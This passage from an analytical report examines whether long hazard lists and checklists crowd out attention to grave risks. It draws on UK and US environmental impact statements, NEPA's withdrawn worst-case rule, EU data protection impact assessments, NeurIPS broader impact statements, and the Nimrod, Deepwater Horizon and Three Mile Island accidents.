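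Two accounts of this review give different impressions. IEMA, a professional body for environmental assessors, reported that developers were successfully dropping minor issues, and quoted AECOM's Laurence Copleston as calling scoping "fairly effective". Copleston was more guarded in his own article, where he thought scoping was working for some projects but also cited a government review in which people complained that developers' aversion to risk favoured quantity over quality. Developers may keep a minor topic in because they fear an examiner will treat its absence as a reason to refuse the project.

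The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the point about fear comes from the government's review, not AECOM's sample. AECOM counted pages and chapters but did not check which chapters reported a significant effect, so its sample cannot show whether developers kept unnecessary ones. Only one of the 32 decisions was a refusal, so either developers worried too much or their caution kept refusals rare.

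Developers dropped some topics from most projects. Climate change and sustainability, marine mammals, and nature conservation each appeared in five or fewer of the 15. A pipeline across farmland doesn't need a chapter on marine mammals. But leaving climate change out of most assessments of major infrastructure seems to illustrate the opposite worry, that a short list will omit something grave, although some of the statements may have covered it in other chapters. Since 2017, British regulations have required assessors to consider climate change, as well as major accidents and disasters, according to an essay by the lawyer Angus Walker in IEMA's *Delivering Proportionality in Impact Assessment* (2025).

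In the same collection, Clare Siemers explains why officials put topics back into assessments. She reviews assessments for the London borough of Tower Hamlets and finds that consultants who want to drop a topic often don't give enough detail to justify doing so. Without evidence that a significant effect is unlikely, the council has "little option but to scope it back in". This default protects against omissions, but it also means someone has to do some work on a topic before dropping it. Siemers recommends doing just enough to establish whether a significant effect is likely.

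In his essay, Walker complains that the significant harms remaining after mitigation are "buried among the many ES chapters" (an ES is an environmental statement, the British term). He would make developers list them at the front. Siemers reports that non-technical summaries often omit likely significant effects, and that this is a frequent reason her council asks for more information. Since even the summaries often leave out these effects, length can't be the whole problem.

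Walker also mentions text on policy and methods that people copy "from statement to statement". This boilerplate is mostly background, so it may waste a reader's time without weakening the analysis of the worst impact. These are the opinions of experienced practitioners, who didn't measure how common the problems are.

### Fear of lawsuits

Justice Kavanaugh's view that agencies write long statements to survive lawsuits is also popular among practitioners. Wedeking (2025) argues that opponents could always find an effect the agency had studied with incomplete or old data, or another alternative it could have considered. The article is advocacy, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The Council on Environmental Quality also lists possible lawsuits among the causes of length, along with complex projects, the needs of several agencies and the requirements of other laws, but it didn't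 measure how much each contributes.

British statements have grown as well. The statement for the country's first high-speed railway, in the 1990s, had 900 pages, while the one for the first phase of the second, HS2, had 50,000. HS2 is a longer line, but not by enough to explain the difference. Nick Giesler, who worked on both and edited the IEMA collection, says the newer statement reflects a deeper understanding of the environmental effects, but doubts that the public can follow such documents.

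Walker points out that British statements grew longer although the legal requirements changed little, and he suspects that fear of legal challenge caused the growth. He thinks this caution often backfires, because every extra page could contain an inconsistency that opponents can use in court.

US courts can't fully explain why impact statements are so long, since Brazilian statements are even longer. The American average is about 1,700 pages with appendices, compared with 2,993 in Brazil, although the two studies may not have counted in the same way. Even if lawsuits lengthen statements, they don't necessarily crowd out attention to the gravest impact. An agency that expects to be sued may hire more specialists as well as write more pages, and opponents may sue over the gravest impact in particular.

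### A duty to describe the worst case

The nearest historical test of a duty to study the gravest outcome is a US regulation that the Council issued in 1978 and withdrew in 1986. It applied when an agency lacked information about a significant environmental harm. The agency then had to:

1. Disclose the gap.
2. Obtain the information if it was essential to the choice between alternatives and the cost wasn't exorbitant.
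3. Otherwise, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it decided to go ahead, include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was.

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) gives an example from the Council's 1981 guidance. If an agency didn't know how many young fish a cooling-water plant would trap, it had to consider the possible loss of the entire local fishery. A federal appeals court also required a worst-case analysis for a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, where an oil tanker might lose its whole cargo.

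Yost (1983) defended the rule in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* as a way to direct professional attention to harms that were "improbable but unfortunately not inconceivable". He thought it would apply in rare but important cases.

The rule led to a dispute over herbicides that the federal Bureau of Land Management wanted to spray on forests in Oregon. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the herbicides, but nobody had established a safe dose. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the Bureau had to describe the worst case even if it considered that case improbable. The Bureau did so, but in 1984 the court rejected its analysis, ruling that the Bureau should have assumed that the herbicides cause cancer and only then considered how likely that was.

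The Council on Environmental Quality first tried to limit the rule to harms above a certain probability, but dropped the idea after critics objected that agencies could then ignore unlikely catastrophes. In a new proposal, the Council (1985) expressed concern that courts were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", a legal principle that agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

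People who commented on the rule complained that the task had no natural end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, and that there was no accepted method for it. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the fault tree experiments, told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council concluded that the rule made agencies spend substantial time and money on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful.

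That last complaint describes the reverse of crowding out, in which work on the gravest outcome takes effort away from everything else. But the Council relied on comments and court cases rather than a comparison of how agencies had spent their hours. Many commenters also had an interest in the outcome. Of the 184 comments on the 1985 proposal, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. One person suggested that agencies were resisting the rule because they didn't want to admit the harm their preferred projects could do.

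The 1986 replacement kept the first two duties. If the agency still couldn't get the information, it had to explain why the missing information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts with generally accepted methods. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". It no longer had to weigh the project against its dangers in the statement, or give the probability of the harm.

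The new rule gave assessors a stopping point. Its weakness was that there may be little evidence for a hazard that has no track record, even if it could be severe. The rule was in force when officials wrote the environmental documents for the Deepwater Horizon oil well.

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway, reasoning that the duty came from earlier court decisions. It told the Forest Service to write one about the deer near the ski resort if the agency couldn't get enough information for a reasoned assessment. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA itself had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council had good reasons for dropping its own requirement. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing the entire herd, as long as the agency had followed the required procedure.

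This history suggests that a duty to study the gravest outcome needs a clear limit, or assessors and judges will argue about how speculative an outcome must be considered. It doesn't show whether agencies analysed grave risks better while the rule was in force. To find out, researchers could have independent experts grade statements from before and after 1986 that were written with similar gaps in knowledge. The test would be imperfect, because the rule applied when information about a significant harm was missing, and such a harm could be far less serious than a catastrophe.

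### Page limits and more deferential courts

In 2023 Congress wrote the page limits into the statute. A statement can have 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, not counting citations and appendices. According to Bracewell's *Another Big Week for NEPA*, agencies' new procedures require them to certify that they have made a good-faith effort to comply. Appendices are only for bulky material that supports the analysis without expanding it.

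The same law lets an agency allow the applicant to prepare the statement under the agency's supervision, according to Linklaters' *US Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes First NEPA Reform in Over 50 Years*. This could save the agency time, but the applicant drafting the statement would also have the most to lose from a grave finding.

Agencies could get around the page limit by moving text into appendices, which are exempt. An agency with a text of average 2018 length could get down to 150 pages by moving 339 pages into appendices. The new procedures forbid this if the pages contain analysis, but someone has to check whether they do. Giesler describes a British version that he considers good practice. For a major transport scheme near Cambridge, a single team wrote a statement of less than 150 pages and left the technical detail in separate reports.

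Moving text in this way can help readers. A decision-maker may be more likely to notice the worst impact in 150 clear pages, and specialists can still read the rest. But a page limit gives assessors no extra time for that impact if they still do all the same studies.

A short statement can also be shallow. The ski resort's statement was within the 150-page limit, which excludes appendices, but even the magistrate who upheld it found that its discussion of mitigation was "not much more" than a list.

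A good test of the new limits would compare statements from before and after 2023, count every page, including appendices, and have experts grade the analysis of the worst impact. A shift in the courts soon afterwards would complicate that comparison. The Supreme Court decided the Utah railway case 8–0 in May 2025, and federal courts have consistently deferred to agencies since then, according to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026). Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that appeals courts now defer on the shorter environmental assessments too. One held that the case for deference is even stronger there because the law requires less analysis.

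If fear of lawsuits was making statements longer, they should now get shorter, but the page limits would have the same effect. The appendices might help separate the two causes because the limits don't apply to them. If they shrink too, that would suggest the courts had an effect.

Greater deference also weakens one check on bad scoping, because an agency that leaves out a grave effect is now less likely to have to justify the omission to a judge. The railway's opponents argued that the statement did not cover all the project's foreseeable results, such as oil spills and sparks that could start wildfires, according to a report reposted in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). The other side replied that the Surface Transportation Board had considered every proximate effect and ordered 91 mitigation measures.

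The Council on Environmental Quality finished withdrawing its NEPA regulations in January 2026, and agencies now follow their own procedures. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a 2024 appeals court ruling that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, and to a January 2025 order from President Trump. No government-wide regulation now requires agencies to discuss impacts in proportion to their significance, or specifies how to handle a catastrophe that is unlikely and poorly understood. The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act in December 2025, which would amend NEPA again, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

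## Surveys and document reviews of privacy assessments and AI research impact statements

European data protection law, like American environmental law, tries to reserve thorough assessments for the projects that most need them. Researchers have asked the people who write these assessments how they do it, and one regulator has read 79 assessments. AI research offers a useful comparison because in 2020 a leading conference required authors to answer a single open question about the impact of their work. If long forms are the main cause of boilerplate, those authors should have written little of it.

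### How the European assessment works

The General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment only for high-risk uses of personal data, so an organisation first does a short screening, also called a threshold analysis. Some plans always require an assessment. EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*, an overview by an American campaign group, quotes the law's examples, which include large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records and large-scale monitoring of public places.

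A project that crosses the threshold needs a document with at least four parts:

1. A description of the planned processing and its purpose.
2. An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.
3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.
4. The measures planned to deal with those risks.

The third part covers harm to the people the data describes, which may differ from harm to the organisation. It also covers systems that work exactly as planned, such as a camera network that never breaks down or leaks data but still records everyone who walks past.

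This assessment is formally tiered, with a brief check for many projects and a full study for a few. But like NEPA's tiers, the screening sorts whole projects rather than the harms within them.

Screening for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) does seem to filter projects in practice. In spring 2025, Hansen, Runge and colleagues surveyed people who work on these assessments and received 29 usable answers (*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, 2026). Of the respondents, 45% said that about a quarter of the projects their organisation screened went on to a full assessment. Another 24% put the share at about half, and 7% said every project got one. Most organisations (86%) screened with a checklist, the kind of quick yes-or-no task in which people tend to miss rare problems. The survey didn't cover whether the projects that were screened out were harmless.

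Respondents could name up to three major challenges. The most common were the complexity of the data processing (79%) and lack of time (59%), while 24% named a lack of expertise. Lack of time matters here because crowding out depends on people having limited time. The survey didn't list the length of the form as an answer, but respondents could add their own, and one complained of a culture that made the process tedious.

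The survey also shows how stock text could spread. Nine in ten respondents used a text template, about two-thirds used an internal list to help identify risks, and 41% looked at other assessments for ideas about safeguards. Reuse can save time and pass on expertise, and Hansen and colleagues favor more of it. They also cite a literature review by Georgiadis and Poels, who warned that a long list of ready-made safeguards might be more of a risk than an aid. That warning is based on a review of methods, not on observing people use them.

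### What a regulator found in 79 assessments

More than half of the people in that survey rated their own assessments good or very good, and only one called them poor. A regulator that read such documents had a lower opinion of them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, under a sister regulation that requires the same four parts in an assessment. García Sánchez (2024), in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, presented the Supervisor's findings from 72 EU bodies. The Supervisor had asked most of them for their last two assessments, and the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat for ten each, and received 79 assessments in total. Thirty-one bodies had never written an assessment or had none that fitted the request.

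The assessments varied widely in length and contained "lots of box-ticking". In 37 of the 79, the assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms was inadequate. Fifteen lacked the legal minimum content, most often because they addressed whether the processing was necessary but not whether it was proportionate. Many gave risks a numerical score without explaining its basis.

Some bodies identified the relevant risks during screening but left them out of the full assessment, often because the template had no place for them. The simple model of scoping does not account for this weakness of tiered assessment.

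García Sánchez also found too much reliance on methods from information security, with templates that made it hard to address any other type of risk. This is the closest thing to crowding out in the privacy research, since questions about leaks and passwords seem to have replaced questions about people's rights. But the cause could be what the templates asked about rather than how many questions they contained, since a five-item template that covered only security would have the same gap.

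The Supervisor's staff judged that the checklists that worked best had full written instructions, with examples and counterexamples, and made the assessor give a reason for each ticked box. Those features make a form slower to read and fill in. If the staff were right, adding some kinds of text to a form improves the answers. However, García Sánchez gave no scores for the different designs, and the more careful institutions may have chosen the better templates.

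The sample was also unusual because the Supervisor asked only for assessments in which bodies had judged the remaining risk acceptable and so decided they didn't need to consult it. Several bodies said they had never consulted it because their safeguards always reduced the risk enough. The Supervisor had expected more consultations. Assessors of environmental impacts were similarly confident about mitigation.

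### Complaints from the people who write them

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) started with 746 publications and found 45 on how organisations use privacy assessments in practice. Some practitioners described assessments as a formality that organisations complete and then "put on a shelf". Others said the work began too late to change the design. In one study, people called the methods "too onerous" and "too dense and complex".

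The review links empty assessments to outside mandates. An organisation that must produce an assessment can do so to look legitimate while changing as little as possible. Consultants also have an incentive to please the client, because their income depends on it. One practitioner described tension over the final wording of reports when clients wanted to hide the main problems from potential critics. Some of the bland text in assessments may therefore be deliberate, and a shorter form would not prevent that.

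Only four of the 45 studies used surveys, and most of the 28 qualitative studies didn't describe how the researchers analysed their data. The sources also overlap. The remark about the shelf comes from a focus group study, and two of its researchers, with another colleague, later used the same discussions as the first half of a comparison.

*Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) reports that comparison. Sixteen privacy professionals joined the first discussions in January 2018, four months before the European law took effect. In November 2019, the researchers put the same questions to a group that included six consultants, two data protection officers and two academics. Some people attended both times.

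Under the new law, people still complained that assessments were "over-complicated and time-consuming". Participants found templates useful mainly for showing that they had complied. But the number of questions wasn't their only complaint. One consultant called the British regulator's templates "so basic they're just killing me". Others said they had no training in risk assessment and were guessing at how likely a harm was.

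Another consultant reported that up to 80% of people completed a questionnaire when it took only 15 minutes. This gives some support to short forms, although the consultant gave no figure for longer ones. A high completion rate also doesn't show that people thought about their answers.

### Two agencies with the same duty

Interviews can't easily show whether a poor assessment results from a bad form or an uninterested organisation. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, came closer to separating the two by comparing two US departments that wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. Someone with the right equipment can read such a chip without touching it. A 2002 law required both departments to assess the effects on privacy. In its guidance, the White House budget office told both to identify the threats, discuss alternatives and explain the final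 design.

| | State Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document with the chip | US passports | Forms that foreign visitors carry |
| Data on the chip | Personal details and a photograph | An identification number only |
| Length of the assessment | About a page and a half | Two documents, of 8 and 33 pages |
| Treatment of the risks | None | Charts of threats and safeguards |
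| Person responsible for privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties | A full-time privacy officer who reported to the Secretary |

The State Department's assessment didn't mention the radio technology, although department staff had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, as early as January 2003. The department didn't order tests for this until February 2005, months after it had finished the assessment. After public criticism, it added shielding to the passport cover, a code to limit access, and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. A longer or shorter list of questions probably wouldn't have helped much, because the staff already knew about the danger and the assessment still left it out.

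Bamberger and Mulligan attribute Homeland Security's better work to expertise and independence. Its privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had the Secretary's support and kept the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments. She hired lawyers and technologists with privacy experience, and placed privacy staff in the units that ran the programmes. She also set up an outside expert committee, but the department didn't name its first members until February 2005. Both assessments date from 2004, so the committee can only have influenced later work.

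The two departments had the same legal duty, so it can't explain why one assessment was so much better. The form may still have an effect, since the comparison didn't vary it. Two cases also can't show which of Kelly's advantages mattered most. Even her department, according to figures for 2006, had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one.

The difference in length extended beyond these two projects. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group urging the government to take the assessments more seriously, told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while Homeland Security's were 25 to 35 pages (CDT, 2008). In this case, the department that produced the longer documents had also done more of the work. A page limit meant to reduce padding could also have removed the charts of threats.

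Lawsuits probably don't explain why Homeland Security's documents are longer, because nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court when Bamberger and Mulligan wrote their article. They saw the lack of lawsuits as a weakness, and argued that many agencies had also resisted environmental assessments until judges and the White House began to enforce the law. Justice Kavanaugh blamed judges' enforcement of that law for bloated statements. Both accounts could be right, since the threat of a lawsuit might make an agency take an assessment seriously and also write too much.

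### One open question for AI researchers

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. The conference gave authors no list of harms to work through, and the statement didn't count towards the page limit. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that authors could describe theoretical work as having no foreseeable consequences for society.

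*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable", while OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had a 4,337-word statement that discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. The instructions were the same for everyone, so they can't explain this range.

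Opting out was often reasonable, since it may be hard to say anything useful about the social effects of a new theorem. Papers on theory and optimisation made up 17% of the total but about 43% of the opt-outs. Only 2% of papers on applications were opt-outs.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors used literal boilerplate, repeating the sentence the organisers had offered, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Others described the benefits at length and added a brief caveat at the end. One such caveat was that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception".

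| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including fake news and deepfakes | 6% |

These figures include both benefits and harms. Efficiency, the most common subject, was mostly a technical advantage that authors didn't always connect to any effect on society.

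Neither study measured what share of statements named a severe harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues built their categories from the statements themselves, and none was for catastrophic harm. This suggests that such harms seldom came up, but the researchers could have grouped a statement about weapons with the general remarks on misuse, which they didn't count. Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all the statements and found "privacy" 403 times, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. One author may have used the same word repeatedly, so these counts don't show how many statements contained it.

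A low share might also be appropriate, because most machine learning papers can't plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. To find out whether authors neglected grave risks, experts would have to identify the papers that posed one and then check what authors wrote about it in their impact statements.

Authors had little reason to put much effort into their impact statements. In a small survey, most had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the conference set no standard of quality, and that researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks or risks that don't threaten their own interests. Grave risks could therefore get less attention than minor ones even without a checklist.

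In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, including whether others could reproduce the results. One question was, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page for this and the other new requirements, but could use it for something else. Crowding out should appear when the list gets longer and space gets tighter, as happened here. But the organisers also changed the guidance and stopped requiring a separate section, so comparing the two years couldn't isolate the effect of the list.

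### Long forms or weak incentives

There is good evidence that many people answer these questions superficially, but weaker evidence on how much of their text is boilerplate. The NeurIPS studies cover a complete set of statements and document at least one stock sentence, but not how many authors used it. The EU survey found box-ticking, which is different from copying text, although García Sánchez warned institutions against simply copying their suppliers' documents. None of these researchers reported how much text unrelated assessments shared.

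The evidence suggests that weak incentives explain poor answers better than long checklists do. AI researchers answered a single open question with stock text. Under the same requirement, the State Department wrote seven thin paragraphs and Homeland Security wrote 41 pages. These cases show that answers can be poor without a long checklist. A long checklist could still make them worse, particularly for the 59% of Hansen's respondents who were short of time.

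Some of the data for a better test already exist. Ashurst and colleagues published their collection of statements, so a program could count sentences that recur in unrelated papers. The European Data Protection Supervisor could do the same with its 79 assessments and check whether copying increases with template length, though institutions that choose long templates may differ in other ways.

Assigning templates at random would solve that problem. The Supervisor already provides a template that 39 institutions use, so it could give half the institutions a long one and half a short one. But EU bodies have written only 242 assessments since 2018, or about 40 a year. At that rate, collecting 170 for each template, the larger group size suggested for the experiment with planted flaws, would take more than eight years. A national regulator could finish sooner because it supervises far more organisations.

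## Accident investigations: hazard lists before three disasters

Accident investigators know which hazard turned out to matter, so they can look up how the assessors had treated it. This was mostly impossible in studies of environmental and privacy assessments, because few of the harms had happened. The best case against long hazard lists is a British military aircraft that exploded in 2006, and the best case for them is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

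### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, took on fuel from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received two warnings, one for a fire in the bomb bay. Six minutes after the first warning, the plane exploded at about 3,000 feet, and all 14 people on board died. This sequence comes from *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) by Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

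The inquiry concluded that fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in a space low in the fuselage, where the crew couldn't get at the fire. The fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling.

The Nimrod had a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases became compulsory for British offshore oil installations after fires and an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The idea is that operators know their own system best, so they should show how they manage its risks rather than merely follow prescribed rules.

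Part of the work is listing hazards. The British Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, requires the log to show how assessors evaluated each hazard and how much risk remains. Assessors must then either recommend further action or record why the remaining risk is acceptable. A hazard is "open" until someone has finished dealing with it, and "unclassified" if it has no risk rating.

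BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod's design, did the first two phases of the safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened to the fatal hazard.

1. BAE Systems put the risk of fire from the hot pipe on the list as Hazard H73, but didn't assess it properly. H73 was among the 40% of hazards that the company left open and the 30% that it left unclassified.
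2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.
3. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the company's reports.
4. The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable".

H73 is a clear example of a grave hazard that was overlooked in a list, but the order of work mattered at least as much as the list's length. If BAE Systems had chosen at random which 60% of hazards to close, H73 would have had a 60% chance of being closed. If the company had started with the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, it would almost certainly have closed H73, however long the list was.

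Haddon-Cave (2017) thought this was a common fault. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he complained that military safety cases gave "equal attention and treatment to minor irrelevant hazards as to major catastrophic hazards". That is almost exactly the objection to flat checklists. But it was one of a dozen criticisms he made of military safety cases in general, and he didn't report how many hours anyone had spent on each hazard. He also thought consultants often padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor", which would make the length a product of bad incentives.

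### Whether a shorter list would have saved the aircraft

A shorter list would have given BAE Systems fewer hazards to close, but it would not have corrected the assessors' beliefs about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several serious mistakes.

| What the assessors wrote | What was true |
| --- | --- |
| The area had equipment to detect and suppress a fire | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only when the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
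| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

If that last rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop for a year.

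People who flew or serviced the Nimrod could probably have spotted some of these errors in minutes. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. If the same people had worked from a list of four hazards, they could still have credited the aircraft with fire protection it didn't have. They lacked expertise, which is one of the rival explanations for poor assessments, and more time might not have given it to them.

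One flaw was harder to find. A valve that released excess fuel sat just ahead of the space containing the hot pipe, so fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. In the most likely version of the accident, the valve and the pipe both worked as designed, and the danger came from placing them close together. An assessor who went through a list of parts asking how each might break would have missed it. Finding it would have taken a list organised by area of the aircraft, or a careful reading of old incident reports, since fuel had escaped from this valve during refuelling before. Either method would probably have made the assessment longer.

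The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The fleet had lost aircraft in that time, including one that its crew ditched in the sea after a fire. Even a clean record would have been weak evidence of safety, because a fleet with a 5% chance of a fatal fuel fire each year would still have about a one in five chance of going 30 years without one. The permanent refuelling system dated only from about 1989, so by 2004 it had been in use for around 15 years. At the same 5% rate, the chance of going that long without a fatal fuel fire would have been nearly a half.

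### Competition from outside the list

Much of what took attention away from the Nimrod's hazards came from outside the hazard list. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation and savings at the Ministry of Defence. The logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also increased the demands on the fleet, and delays to its replacement kept old aircraft flying longer than planned.

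In 1998 an airworthiness team warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The leader of the Nimrod project team and a senior colleague were so preoccupied with savings and reorganisation that they gave the safety case much less attention than it needed.

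In the simple model of an assessor with a fixed number of hours, this reduces the hours and leaves the list unchanged. If the assessor divides the hours equally among the items, halving the hours takes as much time away from the grave hazard as doubling the number of items would. An investigator who looked only at the document would see a long list with thin entries and might blame the list rather than the shortage of time.

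The inquiry also singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three on the ministry's project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run military logistics. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it had learnt from the mistakes in the safety review and had already made improvements.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases" because the old name encouraged people to assume safety. He also recommended involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register. This keeps a full list of hazards but moves it out of the document that decision-makers read.

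The British nuclear regulator, ONR, still reproduces his criticisms in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, according to the guide's table of contents. In September 2026, the NAD Group, the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment, marked the twentieth anniversary of the accident with a statement, *Remembering Nimrod XV230*. Its director of engineering wrote that the group again faced "significant resource challenges" and must not let them become a distraction. The statement credits the review with a stronger safety culture but gives no figures, so it can't show whether shorter safety cases catch more of the grave hazards.

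### The plans for Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion hit the Deepwater Horizon rig as its crew finished drilling an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven crew members died, according to *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), given to Congress by the two men who had led the presidential commission on the disaster. According to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, the commission found that the spill was foreseeable and preventable but that neither the industry nor the government was prepared to contain a deepwater blowout.

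The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill* describes the list of "Sensitive Biological Resources" in BP's regional oil spill response plan. The list included sea lions, sea otters and walruses, none of which live in the Gulf. The plan had no section on responding to a failure of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should seal a well in an emergency. It also had no provisions for oil reaching the coast.

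The mention of walruses is clearly boilerplate, since it suits an assessment of drilling in Alaska better than one in the Gulf. But it doesn't show crowding out. Someone could have deleted it in a minute, and the plan would still have had nothing on a failed blowout preventer. More likely, nobody at BP or at the agency that accepted the plan read it critically. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, so it had reason to pick out the most embarrassing passages.

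The environmental documents had a different weakness. In 2007 the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that leased the seabed, wrote a statement for lease sales across much of the Gulf. It assumed that a large spill would most likely release a few thousand barrels, but the blowout released millions. After issuing the statement, the agency exempted BP's plan for this well from a separate environmental assessment.

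An accurate estimate of the most likely large spill can still be of little use for planning against the worst one. The agency no longer had to describe a worst case, because the government had withdrawn that rule in 1986. Tiering made the gap worse, because the broad statement covered a typical well and the exemption meant that nobody looked closely at this one. A tiered assessment can therefore miss a grave risk when the team at each level assumes that the other has dealt with it.

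### Injury counts and rare accidents

Two accidents in the oil industry are also evidence that attention to small, frequent harms can displace attention to large, rare ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury at its American refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. In 2010 executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, were visiting the rig on the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

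Injury rates can mislead managers about the risk of a disaster. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of a major explosion. If better handrails and gloves cut the injuries to 70, everyone can see the improvement within a year. If worn-out equipment triples the chance of an explosion to 3%, the chance of a year without one falls only from 99% to 97%. A manager who judges safety by last year's events will notice the drop in injuries but probably miss the increased risk of an explosion.

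The two kinds of accident also have different causes. Gloves don't stop a tank from overflowing, so progress in preventing one kind is little evidence of progress in preventing the other. In his 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave advised managers to look at the statistics to find their most common, serious and habitual risks. Statistics are good for finding the common and habitual ones, but for a serious accident that has never happened at a site, managers would need other evidence, such as records of near misses or tests of the equipment meant to prevent it.

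This is better evidence for displacement than the walrus example, because a panel that studied several refineries found people drawing the wrong conclusion from the minor harms. But it doesn't show that effort shifted from major hazards to minor ones, since BP might have neglected explosions just as badly if it had never counted injuries. The problem was what managers measured and rewarded, so even a list containing only injuries and explosions would have the same problem if only injuries had a monthly figure.

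### Three Mile Island and the largest imaginable pipe break

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a minor malfunction at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania started an accident that severely damaged the reactor. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny stressed how small the initial fault was.

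According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the plant's designers and regulators had asked, "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" One answer was a break in a huge pipe carrying the water that cools the reactor. Engineers studied such breaks diligently and designed plants to survive them. People then came to believe that if they could control large breaks, they didn't need to analyse "less important" accidents.

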